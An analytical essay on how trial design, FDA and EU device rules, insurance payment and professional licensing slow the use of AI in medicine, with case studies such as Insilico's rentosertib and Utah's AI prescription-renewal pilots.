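A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press argued that if a miracle drug for a chronic disease made every patient healthy on every measure after a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies. That is persuasive for diseases that patients can feel. People with osteoporosis usually feel nothing until a bone breaks, so the argument applies to them only if researchers can trust a measurement that changes before then.

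### Bone density in place of fractures

Bone density is the obvious measurement. It can be measured in every woman in the trial, and a scan can show a change within a year or two. A few hundred women might be enough to prove the effect, and the trial would need more only to detect harms.

The effort to have bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. The evidence was scattered among companies that had run separate trials, and nobody had much reason to pay for combining it, because any company can use a surrogate endpoint once someone has validated it. Teslo argues that these problems, rather than the science, held up the effort. She also found the regulatory process needlessly long and opaque. AI could search for promising markers and analyse the combined data, but companies would still have to share it.

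There was also a scientific reason for caution. In 1990, Riggs and colleagues reported a four-year trial of sodium fluoride in women with osteoporosis. Bone density in the spine rose by 35 percent, but the number of spine fractures did not fall significantly, and the women on fluoride broke more bones elsewhere. Fluoride had produced bone that was dense but weak. A surrogate such as bone density that has worked for older drugs may fail for one that acts differently, and AI may well produce more drugs that act in new ways. Some of the 12 years was probably regulatory delay, but doctors who remembered fluoride would have wanted much of the same evidence anyway.

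### Where the money goes

Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in 2015 by looking at cancer, where some trials take far longer than others. They considered two reasons a company might avoid a long project: its managers and investors may be impatient, and its patent is running out. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, which companies usually file before they test the drug in people. If development uses up 12 of those years, the company has 8 years of protected sales. If a surrogate endpoint saves three years, the company has 11, over a third more. American law restores some, but not all, of the lost time.

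The FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, according to Teslo's summary of the study. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. The 112 percent figure is hard to interpret because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. For example, doctors can sample them with a needle, which makes them easier to study. The per-year estimate is more useful, though its range is wide.

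If AI made good drug candidates cheap for every disease, companies would still prefer those they could test quickly. Teslo expects money to go to cancer research while research on ageing lags, because a trial that tests whether people live longer could take decades. Amodei comes close to agreeing about ageing, guessing that the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of it, so that researchers don't have to wait for people to grow old.

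### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). It ranks rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's experimental drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, as the furthest along. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months. This usually takes three to four years, according to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026).

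The first results in patients were encouraging but limited. Insilico's Phase IIa trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, enrolled 71 people for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the margins of error overlapped.

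City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that Rentosertib's Phase III trial began in September 2026 at 47 Chinese sites. It will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029. AI may have saved about two years early in the drug's development, but the trial will still take more than three years, even though each patient is treated for only one. If Insilico divides the patients equally between drug and placebo, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the company doesn't seem to be counting on a large effect.

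Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025 despite an earlier positive sign in Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs. Most conventional drugs fail too, so these cases mean little unless the success rates of the two groups are compared.

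The most favourable comparison comes from the business news site PYMNTS, which reported in 2026 that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from Phase II, against 29 percent across the industry. It added that the figure rests on limited clinical data. In the best-known analysis, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found a Phase II rate of 40 percent, but from only ten trials.

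Four successes in ten is very weak evidence of an advantage. If the true rate were 29 percent, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 12 to 74 percent. Researchers would need results from nearly 70 drugs to tell a true rate of 45 percent from 29 percent, using the same standards as in the formulas above.

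The choice of comparison also matters. The 29 percent is the trade association's average across all company sizes and diseases. A small company with a single drug has good reason to continue after a mediocre Phase II result that would lead a large company to stop, so its drugs can advance more often without being better. Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025), in *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, a report from the data company PitchBook, called the 40 percent "in line with historical averages". Yet their table compared it with the 29 percent and used it to project that a drug's overall chance of approval could rise from 8 to 18 percent. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* then reported that AI-focused companies beat the industry average.

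IQVIA made a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and similar companies that don't. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI group's drugs passed Phase I, a substantial advantage, but the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, warns that the AI group is small and that too few drugs have finished Phase III to analyse. The Phase II result is still mildly good news, because if AI were only helping weak drugs through the safety tests, more of the AI group's drugs should have failed in Phase II.

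This pattern makes sense because, in most of the programmes IQVIA studied, AI designed a molecule to act on a target that scientists already knew. A well-designed molecule is less likely to poison people, which helps in Phase I, but Phase II also tests whether the target matters enough in the disease. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, concedes that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, and says too few have completed late-stage development.

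### Choosing the patients

AI might shorten trials more by predicting which patients will respond than by designing better molecules. Suppose a drug has a strong effect (d = 0.8) in a quarter of patients and none in the rest. The average effect is about 0.2, and a trial that enrols all patients needs 392 people per group. If a model could identify the responders in advance, 25 per group would be enough. The company would have to screen about 200 people to find the 50 it needs, still far fewer than the 784 it would otherwise enrol. Regulators would probably approve the drug only for predicted responders.

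In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan favours this approach. He works for Noetik, a startup that tries to match cancer drugs to patients, so he has a stake in it. He thinks the main problem is the expense of testing drugs, since researchers rarely lack ideas for them. He describes other companies that use records from past trials to replace some of the placebo group, or that look for early signs of an outcome that would otherwise take years to observe. The models for this work need data from people, which is costly to collect and which companies are reluctant to share. Mahajan admits it isn't obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

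Even a good prediction can make a trial longer if it comes late. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* gives the example of a company that decides to exclude a group of patients after it has settled its trial plan. Ethics boards then have to approve the change, hospitals need new consent forms and staff need retraining. The essay estimates that this costs $150,000 to $300,000 and takes three to six months or more.

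## How do device rules slow AI-enabled medical products?

Unlike the pill, the software that reads bone scans is a medical device under American law, as are pacemakers and X-ray machines. Most devices need much less evidence than a drug, and a company can often sell a new one without first testing it on patients. The wait for AI products is often short. The rules may affect what companies choose to build more than how long they wait, since a device that resembles an older one is much cheaper to launch than one that does something new.

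### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device, such as ventilator tubing, usually only has to register with the agency. A moderate-risk Class II device normally goes through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". This means the new device has the same intended use, and its technology is either the same or differs only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

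A new device with no predicate falls into Class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Since 1997, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device has been able to request a De Novo classification instead by showing that ordinary controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, competitors can use the device as their predicate. High-risk devices stay in Class III and go through premarket approval (PMA), the strictest review, which normally requires clinical evidence.

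The costs in the table come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show | Average FDA-related cost | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence | $24 million | 90 review days |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, no predicate | Reasonable safety and effectiveness under ordinary controls | no comparable survey | 150 review days |
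| PMA | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies | $75 million | 180 review days, or 320 with an expert panel |

These figures probably overstate what the rules cost, because the companies reported their own costs and would have run some of the tests even if the FDA hadn't required them. The FDA's fees are a small part of these costs. In the 2026 fiscal year, it charged about $26,000 for a 510(k), $174,000 for a De Novo request and $579,000 for a PMA.

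Actual waits are longer than the targets because the review clock stops while a company answers questions. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to decision, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). De Novo requests often take closer to a year.

The 510(k) route accounts for 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, or 96 percent, according to a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA's own list had grown to 1,614 devices by its update of 4 September 2026. The agency warns that this list is incomplete, because its staff compile it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The FDA authorised 335 of the listed devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024, so there is little sign yet that a shortage of reviewers is holding AI devices back.

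### Why it pays to be second

Suppose the company has two ideas for its software. The first is to measure bone density on the usual scan more accurately than existing programs do. The company can name one of those programs as a predicate, compare the two on stored scans and expect a decision in about five months. The second is to estimate from an ordinary chest X-ray how likely someone is to break a hip in the next five years. If no device on the market has that intended use, the company has to go through De Novo, agree with the FDA on what would count as proof, and probably find old X-rays of thousands of people whose later fractures are on record. A rival can then name the finished product as its predicate and skip much of this work.

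*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first high-risk device in a product category spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than those that followed, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. She also found that small firms were less likely to introduce the first device in a category. Her sample covered 847 premarket approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

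Stern found little evidence that approvals took longer because reviewers needed time to understand a new technology. Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but they fell when the FDA published guidelines for a type of device. Much of the 7.2 months therefore looks like regulatory delay, because patients gain nothing while a company guesses which tests the agency wants.

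The study covers only approved devices, so it misses any that companies abandoned or never submitted. Its data also end before modern AI, and few AI devices go through PMA. The 34 percent figure may not apply to De Novo requests, but the cause Stern identified probably does, because a company with a new kind of AI product often has no guideline to follow.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed the rules

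Devices can also stay in a strict class long after their risks are well understood. The FDA took about a decade to move soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, finishing in 1994. Rogers used such moves to estimate how much the stricter rules had held back innovation. He compared 12 types of device that the FDA had moved on its own initiative with similar types that it had not moved at the time. Before the moves, the two groups had followed similar trends.

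Afterwards, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by between 140 percent and a little over 300 percent, depending on the comparison. Later patents cited the new ones two to three times as often, so the extra patents weren't just trivial variations. The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Before the move, the average device type attracted eight patents and one new device a year, and about one newcomer to the industry per decade. After it, the number of newcomers rose to about seven per decade. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced, so not knowing how to deal with the agency had evidently been a barrier in itself.

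The effect on safety is less clear. Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious injuries, but his preferred estimate suggests hospitalisations may have risen enough to matter. With only 12 types of device, he could easily have missed a real increase. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the safety results in an earlier version of the paper as mixed and somewhat noisy.

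Rogers also studied devices that the FDA had moved from Class II to Class I, which freed most of them from review. The rise in innovation was less clear, but hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61 to 71 percent. He attributes the fall to the threat of lawsuits, because manufacturers lost the defence in court that FDA clearance had given them. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't easily escape damages by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA moved another group of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change, which is good evidence for his explanation.

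All these results concern established devices that the FDA had already judged safe enough for a lighter class. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tends to worsen its safety record if the type is less than about 30 years old. ImageChecker, the first radiology product on the FDA's AI list, dates from 1998 and is only now approaching that age. The study therefore supports lighter rules for the oldest kinds of image-reading software, but not for products based on language models.

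### Software that changes after approval

A pacemaker is finished when it leaves the factory, but the company that makes the bone-scan software will want to retrain its model whenever it gets more scans, and may have to when hospitals buy new scanners. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k). If the company retrained every three months and waited five months for each clearance, hospitals would always be using an outdated version. Many companies would probably retrain less often instead.

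Congress created a way around this in 2022, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024. The process has five steps:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from another brand of scanner.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the score the new version must reach and how users will learn of the update.
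3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the rest of the application and authorises both.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol and keeps records. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

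UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has such a plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app lists six categories of change. The company may add newly approved insulins, change the maximum dose a doctor can set, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, and take readings from new glucose monitors. Each update must pass every automated test, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. No update may alter the app's core clinical decisions.

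The plan therefore lets UpDoc add features and support more products, but not improve its medical judgement. Plans for image-reading software can also allow retraining, but only for changes that the company can describe in advance. They can't turn a program that measures bone density into one that chooses a drug. One industry count found 295 AI devices for 2025, of which 30, or about 10 percent, had a plan. IntuitionLabs calls this swift adoption, but it could also mean that most companies find their future changes hard to specify, or don't expect to make many.

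### Which software counts as a device?

Some software avoids these routes because the law doesn't treat it as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that advise health professionals, and the FDA's current interpretation is its final guidance on clinical decision support from January 2026. A program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
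- It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its earlier position slightly in this guidance. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate, if the program meets the other conditions.

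The bone-scan software is a device because it reads images. A program that searches a patient's notes and reminds the doctor of the osteoporosis guidelines, with links to the relevant passages, could qualify for the exemption. The program would lose the exemption if it sent the same advice directly to patients. In general, the more an AI system does without a doctor, the more device regulation applies to it.

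General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside device rules because the legal definition of a device depends on the maker's intended use. Many people ask these chatbots about symptoms, but their makers don't market them for diagnosis. A company that tests its chatbot for medical use and advertises the results takes on a regulatory burden that a less careful competitor can avoid.

### Has the FDA cleared a language model?

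The FDA appears to have cleared at least one product that contains a language model, although sources disagree. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its app was the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance to 23 December 2025. But The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The sources probably disagree because the FDA's summary describes a "Conversation Service" that accepts speech and text but never mentions a language model.

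UpDoc's design helps explain why the FDA cleared it. The law firm Steptoe points out that the doctor sets the treatment plan and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the language model handles only the conversation. The company named an older insulin program, d-Nav, as its predicate. It submitted software documentation and tests of whether people could use the app safely, but no clinical studies. So the 510(k) route can admit quite new technology, as long as its medical function is old. The FDA does not appear to have cleared any product in which a language model makes the medical decision.

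In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designation to at least two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The designation brings priority review but does not allow a company to sell its product.

Medical devices that use generative AI are hard to review because users can ask them anything and the same question can produce different answers. A conversation can also drift from general information into advice about treatment. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) raised the possibility of assessing such products somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The scrutiny would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For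 Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

None of this is policy yet. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments, and the head of its digital health centre says he is aiming for formal guidance. If Stern is right about the cause of the pioneers' delay, clear guidance could save months without reducing the evidence the FDA requires.

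The FDA is testing earlier access on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer products for chronic diseases before authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. In July it chose the glucose-monitor company Dexcom as the first participant. Generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic followed in September, according to *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), which relays a report from the health news site STAT. The FDA plans to admit up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, or about 40 at most.

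### The European Union

The European Union has no central agency that approves most devices. The maker of a low-risk device declares that it meets the rules. For anything riskier, the maker hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to certify devices. Europe's rules used to be lighter than America's, and companies often launched in Europe first.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment into at least Class IIa, so a notified body must certify it. Under the old law, makers could certify most medical software themselves. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the regulation when it took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old law. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates.

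This limited how quickly devices could be certified, and the EU eased the problem mainly by letting older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The extension doesn't directly help a new AI product, which has no old certificate to rely on and must compete for the same notified bodies, of which about 50 had qualified by 2025. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* found that lack of knowledge can also keep start-ups out of the market, and that acquiring the necessary skills costs them money. Rogers's results for inexperienced American firms are consistent with this.

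*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, most of the evidence that these delays reduce innovation came from manufacturers' own statements. It describes a 2026 economic model of the patent life that companies lose while they wait for certification. EU law restores some of this time for drugs but none for devices. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at the EU market by about 13 percent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but lost patent life discourages investment in slow drug trials in the same way.

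The EU's AI Act adds further duties for medical devices that contain AI and need assessment by a notified body, because it treats the AI in them as high-risk. The company must check its training data for bias, keep logs and ensure that people can oversee the system. These duties were due to apply to devices in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, so they can explain little of the current wait in Europe. How much they add to it later will depend largely on whether notified bodies can check compliance with the AI Act and the device rules at the same time, as the Act intends. The Act also has its own version of the change control plan, which lets a company make changes it specified at the first assessment without going through another.

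### Who pays for an authorised device?

Authorisation doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a device. By mid-2024, Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting that IntuitionLabs cites, while the FDA's list had about 950. Part of the gap exists because many devices don't need a separate payment. Scanner makers build AI into machines that hospitals buy anyway, and a hospital may pay for software that saves its radiologists time. But if software mainly prevents fractures years later, the hospital that buys it may never see the savings.

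LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, shows how long payment can take. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis by itself. It got its own billing code in January 2021 and a national Medicare price in January 2022, almost four years after authorisation. A typical device review takes far less time. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American billing records from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to medical AI. Only two uses, diabetic eye disease and coronary artery disease, had more than 10,000 claims each.

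Payers may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to device law. A review of 691 cleared AI devices found that only 1.6 percent cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1 percent reported patients' health outcomes. An insurer deciding whether to cover the bone-scan software would want to know whether it leads to fewer fractures, but the 510(k) route doesn't require the company to show this. The company may save several years at the FDA and then have to run a trial for insurers. Regulation causes part of Medicare's delay, because law determines what Medicare can pay for and how, but it doesn't cause the wait for private insurers if they would have demanded the trial anyway.

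Alongside TEMPO, Medicare is testing a model called ACCESS, which pays for measurable improvements in patients with chronic conditions instead of for each service. Its first participants started in July 2026. Companies in TEMPO offer their products within ACCESS, so they can earn money while collecting data that both the FDA and Medicare will use.

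## How do licensing and employment rules limit the work AI may do?

Even if the FDA authorises the bone-scan software and an insurer pays for it, a hospital can't simply give the software the work. Other rules govern who may do a job, who must check it and how easily an employer can dismiss the people who do it now. Four kinds of restriction can keep a person in a job that AI could do.

| Restraint | Example | What would lift it |
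|---|---|---|
| A licence that reserves an act to people | Only a licensed practitioner may prescribe | A change in the law, or a waiver |
| A duty to have a person review each decision | A doctor must approve every refill that AI recommends | Permission to check fewer cases |
| A law or contract that protects jobs | A union contract bans driverless cranes | A new law or a new bargain |
| Liability | A hospital keeps a radiologist because it fears a lawsuit | Insurance, or court rulings that make the risk predictable |

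Licensing laws and union contracts remain in force even when an AI system has a good safety record, though such a record may lead a regulator to accept less checking or an insurer to cover the risk.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about 22 percent of employed Americans hold a government licence. Kleiner and Krueger, using a different survey, conducted in 2008, estimated that 29 percent needed one for their work, compared with about 5 percent in the early 1950s. Neither figure measures how much work is closed to AI. Licensed workers also do tasks that need no licence, such as typing up a nurse's notes. Licensing can also delay unlicensed work, as when a clinic's staff have nothing to do until a doctor signs a form.

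### Prescriptions without a doctor

US federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a state-licensed practitioner. In January 2026, Utah and the start-up Doctronic launched a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient answers questions online, and the software checks the prescription history and decides whether to renew. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, and the fee was $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

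Utah allows the software by adjusting or setting aside particular state rules for one company and one product, not by licensing it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can grant two one-year extensions. A licensed physician's name goes on every refill, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance against the AI's mistakes. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and continuing after that requires a new decision by the office.

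Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah began with a doctor approving each refill before it went to a pharmacy. Once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in a group of drugs, the office overseeing the pilot can let the AI send refills in that group directly. After seven months, doctors were still reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of them.

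These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged from information the AI had gathered. Agreement between a doctor and a program is also weak evidence of whether patients did better. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

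The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued mainly that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Doctronic replies, in effect, that its software checks more of this than a busy doctor does. Either could be right, and a trial that followed patients' health would be better evidence than a count of how often the software's decisions match doctors'. The state kept the pilot running but removed two drugs from the list.

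Lawyers also worry about who pays when a refill harms someone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility. The physician whose name is on the refill may never have seen it, and no court has yet decided how much blame that physician would bear.

In October, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for acne. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then review those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and later check a monthly sample of at least 10 percent, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One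 State* (2026). To move to lighter review, the app must match the doctors' decisions at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case it should have stopped, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

A state can't waive federal law, however. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that both federal and state law technically rule out AI prescribing, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A company that expands on this basis is relying on the FDA not to change its position.

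A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would remove that uncertainty by allowing AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the state must have authorised the AI to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised it. So the bill would not itself license any AI. It was still in a House committee in July 2026, and it lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

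California's new law AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Therapy and legal advice

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, effective immediately. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public there, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions alone. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but its 2025 law requires the chatbots to identify themselves as AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

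The Illinois law probably keeps some patients from getting a useful treatment. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues reported a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built at Dartmouth College, in 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half in four weeks, far more than among people on a waiting list. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the researchers monitored the conversations for danger, so the trial is better evidence for supervised use than for a chatbot on its own. The law also doesn't stop people from telling their troubles to a general chatbot that nobody sells as therapy.

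Every American state also restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though people may always represent themselves and publishers may sell forms and general information. A chatbot is probably allowed to explain how evictions work, but telling a tenant which defence to use may count as practising law, which states define differently.

Courts have not made the law much clearer. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train people who weren't lawyers to help debtors answer lawsuits for free, using a one-page form. A federal judge in New York allowed this in 2022, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in September 2025 and sent the case back. If these volunteers can't be sure their help is legal, a company offering a chatbot can't be sure either. The best-known action against a "robot lawyer", the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, concerned advertising rather than whether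 software may give legal advice. The company had advertised its service as a substitute for a lawyer without testing whether it was one, and paid $193,000.

Lawyers may use AI freely for drafts, but according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, California has banned them from handing core work over to AI entirely.

### Do licences protect the client?

The usual defence of licensing is that clients can't judge the quality of what they buy. A patient who recovers, for example, doesn't know whether the doctor helped. Good practitioners therefore can't charge more than bad ones, and some leave the profession. A minimum standard then helps good practitioners as well as clients.

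There is evidence that licensing can protect patients. Anderson and colleagues estimated that American laws requiring midwives to have a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent in the early twentieth century. Those laws set a standard where there had been almost none. Today's disputes are usually about whether another group may do work that doctors already do, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2016, Kleiner and colleagues found that when states let nurse practitioners work and prescribe with less supervision, the price of a child's check-up fell by 3 to 16 percent, with no change in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But Chan and Chen found that in the emergency departments of veterans' hospitals, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer than doctors' patients and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions. The results may differ because the first study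 looked at routine care and the second at emergencies.

The argument that patients know too little to judge quality is weaker for AI than for doctors in one respect. A licensing board can't watch every doctor, so it relies on degrees and exams, but a regulator could test one program on thousands of old cases and publish the results. Patients would then have better information about the program than about their doctor. However, a flaw in the program would affect every patient at once, and its maker can change it after the test. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor gets a tool accepted for one purpose and then changes it with less scrutiny. These risks are a good reason to license the AI separately or retest it after each change, but not to require a human to sign every prescription.

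### What checking costs

Utah's first phase, like much of the law now appearing in American states, rests on human review of AI's work. Review puts a ceiling on what each worker can produce. If c is the time needed to check a case, as a share of the time the whole case used to take, then

output per worker ≤ 1 / c

If a doctor must check each case, and checking takes a quarter of the time the case used to take, output per doctor can't rise more than fourfold, however fast the AI is. This is Amdahl's law, with the doctor's review as the step AI doesn't speed up. If two doctors must each review every case, as Holland & Knight says Nolla's first phase requires, the limit falls to twofold.

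Utah's results make it possible to see what happens as the rule loosens. Suppose checking a renewal takes a quarter of the usual time, and a case that the AI passes to a doctor takes as long as it always did. With the 28 percent of cases that Doctronic's AI passed on, a doctor's average time per request under full review is

0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.46

which means that each doctor can handle about 2.2 times as many requests. The table shows other arrangements.

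| What doctors check | Doctor's time per request | Requests per doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Every renewal | 0.46 | 2.2 times as many |
| One renewal in ten | 0.30 | 3.4 times |
| No renewals | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| No renewals, and the AI no longer passes on cases out of excess caution | 0.19 | 5.2 times |

Reviewing a 10 percent sample instead of every renewal achieves nearly all the gain of dropping review altogether. Beyond that point, the AI's own caution limits output more than the rule does. This result depends heavily on the assumption that review takes a quarter of the time a doctor previously spent on each renewal. A doctor who reads the whole record before approving may need as long as before, and full review would then remove the gain entirely.

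Some of this checking would happen under any law. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls it a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He argues that wherever someone is accountable for the result, the gain from AI is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. He cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent, and a trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI. The trial used AI from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models, but the general point still holds. As with delay, only the checking beyond what a careful employer would do anyway can be attributed to regulation.

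Required checks can also be worthless. Frey describes how the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with invented citations that its own review had missed and the opposing lawyers found. A tired reviewer who approves everything increases output without protecting anyone, so carefully checking a sample of cases may be both safer and cheaper than rushing through all of them.

California's ban on AI-only dismissals requires human review and should place little burden on employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person confirm the decision using other evidence or the data behind it, and must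 give the worker written notice. The law does not define "primarily", so courts will have to. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

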